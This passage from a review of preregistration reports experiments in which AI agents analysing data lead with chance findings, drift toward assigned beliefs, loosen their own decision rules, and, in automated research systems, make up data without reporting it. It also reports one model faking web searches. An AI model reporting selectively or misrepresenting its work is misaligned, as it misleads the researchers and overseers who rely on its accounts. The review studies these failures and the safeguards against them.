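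Many more researchers have tried preregistration than use it routinely. Sarafoglou and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which 39% of social and behavioural scientists had preregistered at least one study. In another survey they cite, 39% of health researchers agreed that all studies should be preregistered, compared with 17% of researchers in other fields. Health researchers may favour it more because medical journals have required trial registration for two decades, and people tend to mind a routine less once everyone has to follow it.

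### Who pays for replication

No large project has relied on ordinary research grants. Arnold Ventures, a private foundation, paid for the cancer biology replications, and DARPA paid for SCORE. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation extended SCORE's work with a grant for automated ratings of research claims (Center for Open Science, 2023).

National funders have been slower to take part. The Dutch Research Council was the first to offer grants specifically for replication, and *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Bruine, Hillebrink and Man, 2026) reviews ten years of the programme. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of research, has announced a plan to strengthen replication and reproducibility. Aaron Brown attacked the plan in *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (Reason, 2026),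 complaining that the agency had asked the researchers it funds whether it should audit them. Those researchers have an obvious interest in the answer, but auditing every grant would be extremely expensive at the prices above.

Funders can save money and time by planning for checks from the start. Errington and colleagues point to DARPA, which in some programmes sets aside part of the budget for an independent team to verify the results. That team can get protocols and materials while the original researchers are still working on the project, which would have avoided much of the trouble in the cancer biology replications. The Children's Tumor Foundation has combined grant review with Stage 1 review, so one successful application brings both funding and a journal's promise to publish. This spares researchers a second round of review and assures the funder that it will see the results even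 if they are null.

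## Experiments on AI agents that analyse data

A replication can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but AI agents have made a first analysis almost free. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that an agent needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to try roughly 100 specifications and write up one of them. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

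Preregistration exists because human researchers selectively report the analyses that worked, often without noticing. An AI agent has no career to advance, but it usually works for someone who wants a result. Experiments since September 2025 have tested whether agents also report selectively. The results differ between models released within months of each other, so each result applies only to the versions tested.

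### False findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues (November 2026) simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. They told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and invited the agent to compare outcomes and groups of participants. They also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

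A single test fixed in advance would have been significant in about 5 of the 100 datasets. The agents, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, led with a significant result far more often:

| Model | Reports led by a significant result | Median number of tests counted | Applied a correction for multiple tests | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
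|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

The last four columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result.

The chosen analyses were sound on their own. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on fresh data with no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant, about what chance would produce. The false findings came from searching through many analyses. If the tests were independent, testing each of the 18 outcomes once would produce at least one significant result 60% of the time, and about 76 tests would do so 98% of the time.

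An agent might behave unusually on simulated data, so the researchers also took data from three recently published economics studies and assigned the treatment at random, which removed any real effect. GPT-6-Luna still led with a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show that agents select more than a person would if given the same request. But the request was ordinary and did not call for a significant result.

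The last column of the table counts only false findings that the report's opening gave no concrete reason to doubt. These rates are roughly 83% for GPT-6-Luna, 62% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 23% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 19% for Claude Opus 5.5. Reports from the two Claude models often opened with a warning that the finding failed a correction or could be chance, so they were much less misleading than the models' headline rates suggest, at least to someone who reads beyond the p-value.

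### Why the agents' own corrections did not help

Most of the agents corrected for the many tests they had run, but the corrections seldom changed the headline. No agent submitted the corrected p-value for its main finding, and at most a quarter of the reports of significant results gave the corrected figure in their opening lines.

Moving the corrected p-value to the top would still not restore the 5% guarantee. A Bonferroni correction requires the researcher to fix the list of tests in advance, but an agent counts the tests it happened to run. The forking-paths problem therefore remains, because an agent that finds something interesting after six tests and stops will correct for six, although with other data it might have run forty.

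Gunsilius and colleagues measured how much the list varies. They gave agents the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify. GPT-6.1-Sol reported an effect with p = 0.027, counted 26 specifications, and applied a stepwise Bonferroni correction, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

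On random subsets of the same restaurants, the agent counted between 6 and 194 tests. In 200 further runs on all the restaurants, with the state labels shuffled, it counted between 12 and 1,252, although half of those counts fell between 24 and 36. In 25% to 36% of the runs on subsets, it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. A valid list would have to include every analysis the agent might report, and the researchers found 129 different ones. Correcting for just 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1. The agent's list was therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, but correcting for it was still enough to make the finding non-significant.

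Corrections can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. Three of the uncorrected runs kept findings with p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, while corrected runs rejected findings in the same range. Gunsilius and colleagues instead propose correcting the p-value by rerunning the agent on subsets of the data.

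### How an assigned belief shapes an analysis

Agents can also select results that fit an opinion. Miao and colleagues (July 2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and then told it to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result. They assigned twenty agents to each side of each of four questions: immigration and welfare support, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

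The agents on the two sides reached different conclusions on all four. For immigration, their estimates differed by an average of 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 average difference between human teams with opposed views who had analysed the same survey.

That percentage is less reliable than it appears, because Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis casts doubt on the human gap. But the gap between the agents does not depend on the comparison with humans. A gap of 0.008 appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

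Each agent worked through ten rounds. In each round it tried ten specifications with all its earlier results in view, and at the end it chose one of the 100 for its report. According to the agents' logs, the two sides got nearly identical estimates in the first round, and the gap then grew from round to round as the agents explored different kinds of analysis.

One pair of agents shows how this could happen. Both began with a simple regression that associated more immigration with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent noted the consistently negative results. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained the result, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. Either response is defensible. But if an agent looks for confounders only when a result contradicts its belief, its conclusions will drift towards that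 belief even if each analysis is defensible.

The choice of immigration measure had the largest effect. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the rate of arrival tended to give positive ones. The odds of using the arrival rate were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the analysis choices, each side more often chose the options that favoured its belief.

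The agents' final selection then widened the gap. On every question, the result an agent chose to report was closer to its assigned belief than the average result from its tenth round. Miao and colleagues found that exploration and final selection both contributed substantially to the gap. Logging every specification would therefore expose only part of the bias, because the agents' beliefs had also influenced which specifications they tried.

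### Whether a stated belief shifts the estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no such shift a month earlier. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each, on the same immigration question. They ran each agent another 20 times with a prompt telling it that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average standardised estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents, a negligible change away from the belief in the prompt. Among the human teams, the average was −0.013 for those most opposed to immigration and −0.001 for those in the middle.

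Gunsilius and colleagues then reran Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with the original prompts and three models. They first repaired the data file, which listed the wrong country for some respondents.

| Experiment | Model | Beliefs compared | Estimate used for each agent | Shift towards the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | For and against immigration | The one it chose to report | Yes |
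| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Against immigration and none stated | The average of all it ran | No |
| Rerun by Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | For and against immigration | The one it chose to report | Yes |
| Rerun by Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | For and against immigration | The one it chose to report | No |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the two newer models, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its belief. Both Claude models ran in the same agent software, so the newer one seems harder to steer with a stated belief, at least on this question. GPT-6-Luna ran in Codex, which may have contributed to its result. Nobody has rerun the coffee, social media or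 gut bacteria experiments in this way.

Study design, as well as the choice of model, may explain why Alizadeh and colleagues found no effect. GPT-5.5 did not shift in their study, but GPT-5.4, a neighbouring release, did in the other. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate a run produced, which hides any bias in the choice of a final result. They also compared an anti-immigration belief with no stated belief, a narrower contrast than one between two opposed beliefs.

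The direction of the belief could also matter. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, 71% of all acceptable specifications gave negative estimates, so an agent told to expect a negative effect may have had little reason to search further. An agent with a pro-immigration belief would have had more contrary estimates to explain, but Alizadeh and colleagues did not test one. Running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the ten-round design would help separate these explanations.

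A model that ignores an assigned belief can still select significant results. GPT-6-Luna, the model that led with false findings 98% of the time, ignored its assigned belief in the rerun. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues asked it to write a brief for a group that favours more open immigration and to lead with the most compelling finding. It tested six outcomes, called this a "breadth check" in its log, and led with the one that had the clearest negative estimate, even though that result was awkward for the client. Thirteen of 20 runs led with the same analysis, as did 11 of 20 runs for a group on the other side. The agent was not biased towards either client, but on random subsets of countries it was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose this analysis when the p-value was at least as low as in the original run.

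### Verdicts that changed while the estimates did not

Agents also have to state in their reports whether the estimates support the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this step separately with a third prompt, in which they told agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

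Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 2 of 20 runs (10%) under the neutral prompt and 18 of 20 (90%) under the confirmatory prompt. Its estimates changed far less. The average share of significantly negative estimates rose from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. With only 20 runs per prompt, the experiment could have missed a moderate shift in the estimates, but not one as large as the shift in verdicts.

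Codex with GPT-5.5 hardly changed its verdicts, going from 3 supportive runs to 5, but the share of its estimates that were significantly positive fell from 16% to 5%. Alizadeh and colleagues think this suggests that the instruction did not steer its choice of specifications. It could equally suggest that Codex searched in a way that avoided unwelcome results, though the difference may be due to chance.

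Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule says in advance which results would count as support, such as at least four of six outcomes being significantly negative. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans contained a decision rule (12 by another count in the paper), compared with 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. Among the runs without a rule, 2 of 9 found support under the neutral prompt, compared with at least 10 of 12 under the confirmatory prompt.

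Judging by the same numbers, missing rules do not seem to have been the main cause. If 18 confirmatory runs found support and no more than 12 of them lacked a rule, then at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also found support. Under the neutral prompt, by the first count, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. A rule written under an instruction to find support did not protect the verdict from that instruction. Only 2 of the 20 confirmatory conclusions quoted a rule from the plan.

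In a few runs, the agent openly adjusted the rule. In one, it decided that 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction were enough. In another, it acknowledged that its conclusion depended on how it summarised the results, then chose a looser count over the non-significant test that its plan had made primary.

The agent selected results because the confirmatory prompt asked it to, but a reader who sees only the conclusion could still be misled. An audit of the estimates alone would have found almost nothing wrong with these runs. Human analysts' conclusions can also diverge from their results. Across the human teams that studied immigration, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

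In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model finished statistics and varied only the instructions, so only its interpretation could change, not the estimates. When the data showed a genuine effect, the model described it correctly in all 30 responses to a neutral request. When told to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, it misjudged the effect in 29 of 30 responses, usually by treating it as suspect. Another language model judged the responses, which adds some uncertainty, but judging errors are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

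Pressure did not always change the model's factual claim. In one dataset, the apparent difference between groups disappeared after adjusting for response length. The model interpreted this correctly in all 120 responses, whatever the instructions, although critical instructions made its tone harsher. The robustness check failed so clearly that the model seems to have had little room for another interpretation.

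### What agents planned and what they ran

In the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, each agent wrote a research plan as well as an analysis script and a conclusion. The researchers compared the number of analyses in each plan with the number the agent ran, and did the same for 20 of the human immigration teams:

| Analysts | Average planned | Average run | Run for each one planned |
|---|---|---|---|
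| Human teams | 9.8 | 16 to 18 | 1.8 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 20.3 | 52.9 | 2.6 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 18.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |

The human figure is a range because the paper's own numbers differ slightly.

On average, Codex looks the most faithful to its plans, but some of its runs produced far more or far fewer analyses than planned. Its plans all implied between 14 and 21 analyses, while its runs produced between 2 and 58, with three runs producing only two each.

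Claude Code's ratio probably makes it look less faithful to its plans than it was. The researchers calculated the planned number by multiplying the number of outcomes in the plan by the number of immigration measures, so extra checks did not count as planned. But 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, which no human plan mentioned. Many of the additional analyses may therefore have been in the plan. Counting analyses also doesn't show whether an agent kept to the outcome or exclusions in its plan, which an audit of human preregistrations would check.

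Agents can reliably follow a rule that somebody else sets, but this is useful only if the rule is a good one. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions and told it to report a named one whatever the result. It did so in every rerun. It followed instructions just as reliably when told to report the named regression only if the result was significant in the client's favour, and otherwise to pick the most favourable alternative.

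### Which requests agents refuse

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which the two agents analysed data from published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. When the prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically through specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open.

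This last result helps explain why ordinary requests were harmless in Asher and colleagues' experiment but not in Gunsilius and colleagues'. An agent asked to estimate one effect in an existing study has far fewer analyses to choose from than one that may pick among 18 outcomes and any subgroup. The request for a "compelling" finding also sounds like normal scientific work, so it may not trigger a refusal.

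Claude Sonnet 5.5's behaviour depended heavily on the setting. In 97% of reruns on the minimum wage data, it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result. In one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." Its choice of analysis did not depend on whether the result looked favourable. GPT-6-Luna almost never declined, and GPT-6.1-Sol never did. Both were nearly twice as likely as usual to choose their original analysis when it looked favourable.

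Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of the reruns, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised a famous study. However, disguising the data made little difference. The same model led with a significant result in 74% of the simulated trials with no effects, so good behaviour on one task is evidently poor evidence of good behaviour on another.

### Why the finished report hides the selection

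Reviewers rarely catch this kind of bias because each reported analysis can be defensible. Miao and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.4, judge the 160 final analyses from summaries of their methods. It found no major error in 137 of them (86%), and the pass rates for opposed beliefs did not differ significantly. An AI reviser had already repaired some of the statistical methods, so the pass rate for unrevised work would probably be lower.

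People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, and at least two of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 (70%). Miao and colleagues call this moderate agreement, using a statistic designed for cases where most items pass. But two reviewers with pass rates of 86% and 78% would also agree about 70% of the time if their judgments were unrelated, so the AI review is weak evidence that any particular analysis was sound. The human review better supports the main point, that analyses from both sides could satisfy experts who had not seen the search that produced them.

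Selection can also be part of a system's design. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate machine-learning research from experiment to finished paper. To keep the systems from relying on remembered answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

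Machine-learning researchers set aside test data to measure how well a finished method works on new cases. Neither system trained on the test data, but both could see the test results when choosing which experiments to report. Both favoured experiments that did well on the test, even when their earlier results were weak. Suppose a system tries 20 equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 test items. If their errors are independent, the best score will average nearly 73%, and a paper that reports only that method will claim an improvement that does not exist.

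Luo and colleagues saw no deliberate misuse of performance measures, though the systems' choices were sometimes arbitrary. Both systems occasionally made up data or used only part of the data provided, without reporting this in the paper.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could detect such problems by having a language model audit the systems' work. Given only the finished paper, the model classified 51% of cases correctly, about the same as random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code.

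## Registering an AI agent's plan before it runs

An audit of an AI agent's logs can expose selective reporting, but only after the agent has finished. Registration would commit the agent to a plan beforehand, as it does for human researchers. In AI research, people use "registration" for three different commitments: a researcher can register an experiment on AI models, an AI agent can register the hypotheses it is about to test, and a developer can register a prediction about how its own model will perform or behave.

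### A template for experiments on AI models

Many researchers now run psychology experiments on language models, either as cheap stand-ins for people or to learn how the models themselves behave. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a registration template for this work. It asks for the usual hypotheses and analyses, and adds choices that don't arise with human participants:

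| Part of the template | What the researcher records | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact model version, access date, randomness settings, and limits on length, time and retries | Switching models or settings after seeing results |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction and example, word for word | Rewording the question until the expected answer appears |
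| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses | Presenting a tuned prompt as a first attempt |
| Confirmatory tests | The main outcome, the test, the decision rule, and the version and prompt of any model that scores the answers | Choosing the measure afterwards |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals and garbled answers | Dropping inconvenient answers |
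| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt variant and setting to be tried, with a promise to report them all | Testing six models and reporting the three that "worked" |
| Staged designs | Rules for changing the design after a pilot, such as adding context if accuracy is below 20% | Inventing adjustments along the way |
| Sharing | Where the raw outputs, data and code will be | Results that nobody can check |
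| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | Registering a finished study |

The pilot history is probably the most important addition. A researcher can try fifteen prompts on a model in minutes, while a psychologist testing fifteen versions of a questionnaire has to find people to answer them. The registered prompt may therefore be the one that happened to give the expected result. Vaccaro does not treat trying several prompts as misconduct, since prompts need some development. The template relies on researchers to report their pilots honestly, and Vaccaro did not test whether using it reduces false findings.

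### One experiment with 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro shows how much these choices matter with an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their numerical estimates towards a number they have just seen. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.

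On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. Depending on which models they chose, a researcher could truthfully report that three models from different companies all showed humanlike anchoring, or that none did.

The full range somewhat overstates a researcher's freedom, because most studies would average over the five questions instead of reporting one. Averaging still leaves 486 specifications. Registering one of them prevents a search but reveals little about how the other 485 would turn out, so Vaccaro suggests that researchers can also register the whole grid, with a rule for combining the results.

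### Agents that register their own hypotheses

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that automated research systems log their hypotheses in a central, machine-readable registry before running any simulation or laboratory test. Human researchers often resent the extra work of registration, but an agent could file an entry with one automated request, so skipping it would be a deliberate act. The registry would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish and developers could use to train later systems.

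A shared registry could also show how often agents have tested the same idea. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers to propose hypotheses that extended published papers. For one set of papers, the effective number of distinct ideas was 2.9 when ten hypotheses came from a single model and only 3.6 when they came from ten different models. If only one of ten agents testing the same hypothesis gets p < 0.05, that result will impress a reader much less if they can see the other nine entries.

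This is only a proposal, and Bisht and colleagues report no measured effect on false findings. It would need a way to stop an agent from running the test first and registering the plan afterwards, perhaps by withholding the laboratory tools until the registry confirms an entry.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a working log for a single agent. The agent enters each hypothesis with an observation that the hypothesis predicts and a probability that it is true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. The software lets it mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry, and each entry carries a code computed from the previous entry, so later tampering would show.

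One test of the protocol used questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favours. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps running tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The agent with the protocol regularly made explicit updates, though each condition had only three runs.

The protocol makes an agent's reasoning easier to follow, but it is a weak form of precommitment. The agent picks its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so an agent that favours a hypothesis can raise its probability to 0.81. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or tested them too leniently, and they did not measure false findings.

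### Hiding the estimates until a person approves the plan

In another approach, a person controls when the agent may see results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes HLER, a system for economic research in which a person must approve the question and then the method before seeing the final estimates. The language model proposes and interprets, while fixed code prepares the data and computes the results. A person also decides whether to publish.

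In 200 runs on four datasets, expert reviewers found critical failures in 16% of HLER's runs and 72% of runs by a version without these controls. The failures included impossible research questions, invented references and conclusions that did not match the estimates. A further 80 runs separated the human approvals from the fixed code:

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
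| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the model | 45% failed | 70% failed |

These rates measure defective research, not false positives, and a well-designed study can still report a fluke. The headline comparison also favours HLER, because a run counted as a success if the person found a flaw and refused to publish. Stopping flawed work is useful, but the comparison system had no way to do it. Of HLER's 100 main runs, 35 did not meet the standard for a credible causal design, yet only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 flawed runs therefore seem to have counted as successes because a person stopped them.

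The experiment also can't separate the benefit of hiding estimates from that of having an expert look at the plan. With fixed code, failures fell from 7 in 20 runs to 4 in 20 when a human approved the plan, but the difference could be chance. The final decision comes after the results are known, so a person who prefers positive findings could reject null ones, which in-principle acceptance is meant to prevent.

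### Predictions that developers register

Developers can commit to a forecast before they know how a model will perform. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered a prediction before training ended of how well GPT-4 would do on a test of short programming tasks, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders had to trust its account of which came first.

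OpenAI later registered a harder kind of prediction, about how often a model would misbehave with real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies in each of 20 categories as a forecast. For GPT-5.4, they registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the rates would match the previous model's. The results did not support the hypothesis. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66).

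They also predicted that the method would outperform forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. It did so in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), a result that would not be significant after correcting for even two tests. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

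Williams and colleagues reported these failures openly, which is much of the value of registering a prediction. The team froze its final forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but those forecasts used a method that OpenAI had changed after releasing GPT-5.4. Outsiders cannot verify the outcomes or that the freeze came first, because OpenAI holds the conversations.

Researchers can also register forecasts about other people's models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested registered predictions on public copies of partly trained models. One prediction failed, and the paper reports it as registered. Because those copies already existed, a date alone cannot prove that nobody had looked at them first. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem with 11 forecasts about models that companies had not yet released. Each forecast has a threshold that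 would prove it wrong. The forecasts date from 25 May 2026, two days before the release of Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models they covered. But the registration was internal, so readers must again take the date on trust.

### What a timestamp does not show

A timestamp shows when somebody filed a plan, but not how many trials came before it. Suppose a researcher tries 100 prompts on a model, finds one that gives a striking result, registers that prompt and runs it again. The result will probably hold up, but the rerun provides hardly any new evidence, because the same model tends to give similar answers to the same questions. In contrast, if the walking team registered a lucky pattern and then tested new children, the pattern would usually disappear.

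A timestamp also doesn't show how many other plans the researcher registered. If a researcher registers twenty plans, each for an independent test of an effect that doesn't exist, at least one test will probably be significant by chance. The researcher can then cite only that test's plan, which will have a genuine timestamp.

Even the date on a plan can be weak evidence of when it was written. Many AI researchers keep their plans in Git, software that tracks changes to files and normally takes the date from the author's own computer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relied on a Git record and acknowledges that this is weaker than registration with an outside party.

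Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, strengthened the record by having each run's log store the exact version of the files it used. To fake the order of plan and experiment, someone would have to fabricate hours of model output. Bronder also disclosed that one plan was drafted while its experiment was already running, and that another was saved 18 seconds before launch. The second plan did precede its experiment, but readers can't tell from that what the researcher had tried earlier that day.

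### Locked plans and complete logs

Software can at least ensure that an experiment uses the plan on file. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts the experiment will not run unless the protocol exactly matches the saved version. Researchers record departures from the protocol in an append-only file. A similar lock in *SlowLab* (2026) checked 167 files before the main run, but not the preregistration documents themselves. The team recorded those documents' hashes only afterwards.

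This kind of lock prevents accidental departures from the plan, but a researcher who dislikes the result can save a new plan and start again. Only a log of every run, including abandoned ones, would reveal this. The log would also need to be outside the researcher's control, because anyone with a second computer can run trials without logging them.

Better records make claims easier to check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared several systems with one that keeps the links between evidence and claims. Audits found fewer problems in that system's claims in all nine comparisons, mostly because fewer of them were impossible to verify. The rate of claims that had demonstrably drifted from the evidence varied across systems and settings, so the results are not good evidence that logging makes findings more accurate.

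### Plans that software checks before the data are opened

CONFIRM (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for brain-imaging research, combines several of these safeguards. The agent first writes a plan that names the effect, its direction, the datasets, the adjustments and the number of tests. Software checks that the plan is complete and locks it before anything reads the outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis and applies up to five checks: a correction for multiple tests, measured confounds, statistical power, agreement among alternative analyses, and replication in a second dataset.

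The correction uses the largest of three counts: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log, and the measurements it analysed. If an agent declares one test but its log contains 40, the result needs a p-value below about 0.001 instead of 0.05.

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as diagnoses that had been randomly shuffled, or patients scanned at different sites from healthy people. CONFIRM supported at most 3% of these claims, compared with 23% to 38% for other methods, which included asking a language model to judge the evidence. Among these studies, this test came closest to measuring an effect on false findings.

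The result probably overstates how well CONFIRM works, because most of the flaws break the rules it enforces. A flawed study can also be right, since a sample that is too small may still reflect a real effect. A drawback of CONFIRM's strictness is that it supported at most 61% of the claims that the existing literature supports.

CONFIRM also lets an agent propose a fixed number of revised plans after a failure, but the agent cannot change the question, the predicted direction, the datasets or the pass marks. If a revised plan succeeds, the result counts only as exploratory until the plan has been tested on sealed data that the agent could not use during its search. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the number of tests an agent runs depends on what it sees. Sealed data help with this problem because the plan and the number of tests are fixed before the data are opened.

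A sealed dataset becomes a weaker check as more hypotheses are tested on it. If a hundred agents each test a different false hypothesis on the same dataset at a 5% significance threshold, about five will get a positive result by chance. A registry could therefore allow each team one plan per question, or divide the significance threshold by the number of plans the team files. Either rule requires knowing who is behind each plan, which is difficult when one person can run many agents under different accounts.

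### Testing the plan on a model that does not exist yet

Researchers who use a language model to measure something, for instance by labeling thousands of texts, can register their plan before the model they will use is released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers refine their prompts on current models, register the plan and a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the plan on the first qualifying model released. Testing prompts beforehand then does much less harm, because nobody could have tuned them to a model that was not yet available.

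Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, they found 23 false effects in the first task and 44 in the second. On the next model, 17 of the 23 and 32 of the 44 disappeared. In their own registered test, six of seven disappeared.

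The food result is less impressive than it looks. An effect counted if at least 53% of the answers favoured the second day, but with 100 diary pairs, random answers would reach that threshold about three times in ten. In the published results, 76% of all usable combinations of model and configuration fell below it. A configuration that reached the threshold on one model failed on the next 73% of the time, about as often as one chosen at random.

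This still favors the method, because choosing a successful configuration gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next model. But most of these false effects were small chance variations, not strong results from determined p-hacking. Some of the advantage did carry over in the peer-review task, where configurations that had produced a false effect did so again on the next model 26% of the time, compared with about 12% for all configurations.

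The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days, compared with 19 weeks of plan review in the cancer biology project. The method suits studies that use a model as a tool but works less well for studies of the model itself, because a result that fails on the next model may still have been true of the old one.

### Whether registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar

Vaccaro discusses an objection by Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Expensive experiments discourage people from trying many versions, and a plan can commit them to one. A promise to run an experiment only one way seems to achieve little when anyone can rerun it in half a minute.

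Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register. A researcher could run all 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment for $2,430 in about 20 hours, then publish the best one. Sharing the code would let others reproduce that version but would not reveal the rest. Vaccaro also points to reviews of existing studies, which researchers can reanalyse endlessly at almost no cost. Registering such reviews is now widely endorsed for that reason.

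Vaccaro is right about the temptation, but filing a plan also takes little effort, and a researcher can search first and register afterwards. A single registered specification is therefore weak protection for a one-dollar experiment. At that price, researchers can make stronger commitments, such as registering the whole grid and reporting every result, or waiting two weeks for a new model.

### Registered reports in AI research

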